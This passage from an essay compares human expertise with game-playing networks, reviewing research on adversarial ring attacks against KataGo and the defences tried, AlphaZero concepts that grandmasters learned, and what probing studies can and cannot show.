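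That conclusion seems too strong. An accuracy of 72% suggests that some of the representation carries over, and part of the drop may come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions. The test also used just 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. The large fall in playing strength is better evidence that the network's skill depends on familiar positions.

Unlike a chess network, a language model learns from many fields at once. A general method for solving problems would be more useful to it, because it could apply the method to both mathematics and planning a trip. But few tasks are completely new to a model trained on trillions of words, and it might do well on most tasks with separate heuristics, as the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied did in arithmetic. Good performance across many fields therefore doesn't show whether a model can deliberate about a field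 it has never seen.

### A ring of stones

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is much better than any human in ordinary games. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. Few people in the Go world had expected him to win. 凤凰网资讯, a Chinese news site, reported that in the last game he had five hours of thinking time while KataGo had 20 seconds per move.

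Yet KataGo loses to a strategy that human amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The second program learned to build a small group that KataGo would surround with a ring of its own stones. The second program then slowly surrounded the ring from outside and captured it.

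The attacking program won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than is needed to beat the best humans. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was over 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million simulations per move, and 72% with 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo's search depends on its network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so if the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine moves that would save it.

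A person who misjudges the ring can check that judgement in another way, such as by counting the empty points around it. KataGo recognises patterns very well and also has a search procedure, which its programmers supplied, but its recognition and search share the same mistake. A familiar pattern can mislead deliberation in people too, as in the Einstellung effect. But Bilalić's players mostly missed a quicker way to win, whereas KataGo loses games that it has almost won.

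The test was harsher than anything people face. The attacking program could query KataGo's network while choosing its moves, and it trained against copies of KataGo that didn't learn from their losses. Nobody has searched for weaknesses in a grandmaster this way, and a human who lost a few games to the ring would soon grow suspicious of it.

However, the attack doesn't depend on those advantages. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the program's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won one of them after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

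### Trying to fix it

If a person lost to the ring attack, a short explanation would probably be enough to keep them from losing to it again. KataGo's developers instead started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, using a slightly different ring.

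Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. They put one version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new program around a transformer, in case the type of network KataGo used was the problem. It combines information mainly from neighbouring points and might therefore miss a ring that stretches across the board. New attackers then won this share of their games, with the defending program running 65,536 simulations per move:

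| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training from prepared ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of KataGo's usual network | 78% |

All of these attacks used some kind of ring. To people, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues found that the programs could learn to beat the attacks they had trained on, but didn't reliably beat new ones. People seem to learn the general idea of a surrounded ring from a few cases, while these networks learned narrower patterns from many more.

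A different attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move, but won much less often when KataGo searched more. Search can therefore repair some of a network's mistakes, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

A better network design may reduce this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated layers that process nearby points with layers that connect the whole board. On 24 of the recorded games from the original attack, this reduced the attack's success from 70% to 24%. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, from 59% to 80%. But no attacker had trained specifically against the new network.

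Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play training caused the weakness, since a program that only plays copies of itself may seldom see certain shapes. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks for this test on a million games between strong human players, and the ordinary design was still vulnerable. Self-play is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Strong human players may rarely build these rings either, but they can recognise the danger without having seen many examples.

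### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Networks and people share other patterns. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each preference, they looked for a direction in the network's activations, written as a list of numbers *v*, such that

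*v* · *z*(chosen line) > *v* · *z*(rejected line)

at each step of the two lines. Here *z* is the list of activations for a position, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the researchers favoured those with most of their numbers equal to zero. Each direction they found was a candidate for a concept that explained AlphaZero's choice.

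They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. They kept a concept only if another network got better at positions involving it after studying examples. They also compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, and kept the concepts that seemed to contain information found only in AlphaZero's games.

In one example, White has a strong attack on Black's king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

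Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve chess positions that illustrated particular concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions that illustrated the same concepts. When they were tested afterwards on new positions, they found AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

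This study is small, and some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from getting used to the task. The researchers also selected concepts that another learner could pick up, so the study can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. But it does show that grandmasters can learn, from a few examples, concepts found in AlphaZero's activations that the network developed over millions of games.

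Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have stronger assumptions about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. That would explain why people have trouble finding the queen's retreat, even though they understand it once they see it. The reverse is true of the ring, which people understand easily but KataGo learned only with difficulty.

### Different kinds of evidence

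Researchers know about human thinking mainly from what people say and do. Spoken reports are incomplete and sometimes wrong, and researchers who fit models to behavior can mistake recognition for planning.

Researchers can run a network on the same chess position as often as they like and change a single activation to see whether its move changes. Because they can't remove one planned move from a grandmaster's mind and leave everything else as it was, experiments on networks give much better evidence of cause and effect than experiments on people.

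Evidence about people is easier to generalise, though. All people have broadly similar brains, so we can learn something about chess players elsewhere from a study of 48 Swiss players. A mechanism in Leela's network may not exist in another chess network, let alone in a language model. Psychologists have also studied people in many kinds of situations, while the most detailed work on networks has covered small systems and narrow tasks. So although we know in more detail how a few networks choose a move, we know more about how people in general decide what to do.

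A drop in a probe's accuracy can have more than one explanation. Lomasov and colleagues used probes to detect human chess concepts in Ruoss's network, with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but typically only 50% to 65% by layer 15. They took this to mean that the network's processing becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move. It might also mean that the later layers store the same concepts in a form these probes can't detect, or no longer contain them because the network has already used them to evaluate a move.

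### Why the comparison may still be useful

Human experts may still be a useful model for networks, even though the two differ in some ways. Both have to choose actions with limited computation, and both can save some of it by recognising situations they have learned about. AlphaZero had a different memory, a different kind of practice and no human teachers, yet it developed many of the same chess concepts as human players. The structure of a task can evidently lead very different learners to similar solutions.

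Concepts such as the safety of a king are useful whether or not a system looks ahead, so finding them in a network gives little evidence about whether it searches. The usefulness of search depends much more on limits that differ between people and networks, such as how many steps they can take and how much practice they get.

The comparison is probably most useful for deciding what to test. Much like Bilalić and colleagues, who altered a chess position, Wang and colleagues compared two Go positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed sharply in layer 26. Training KataGo against the attack changed the same groups, so they are a good place to look for the mistake.
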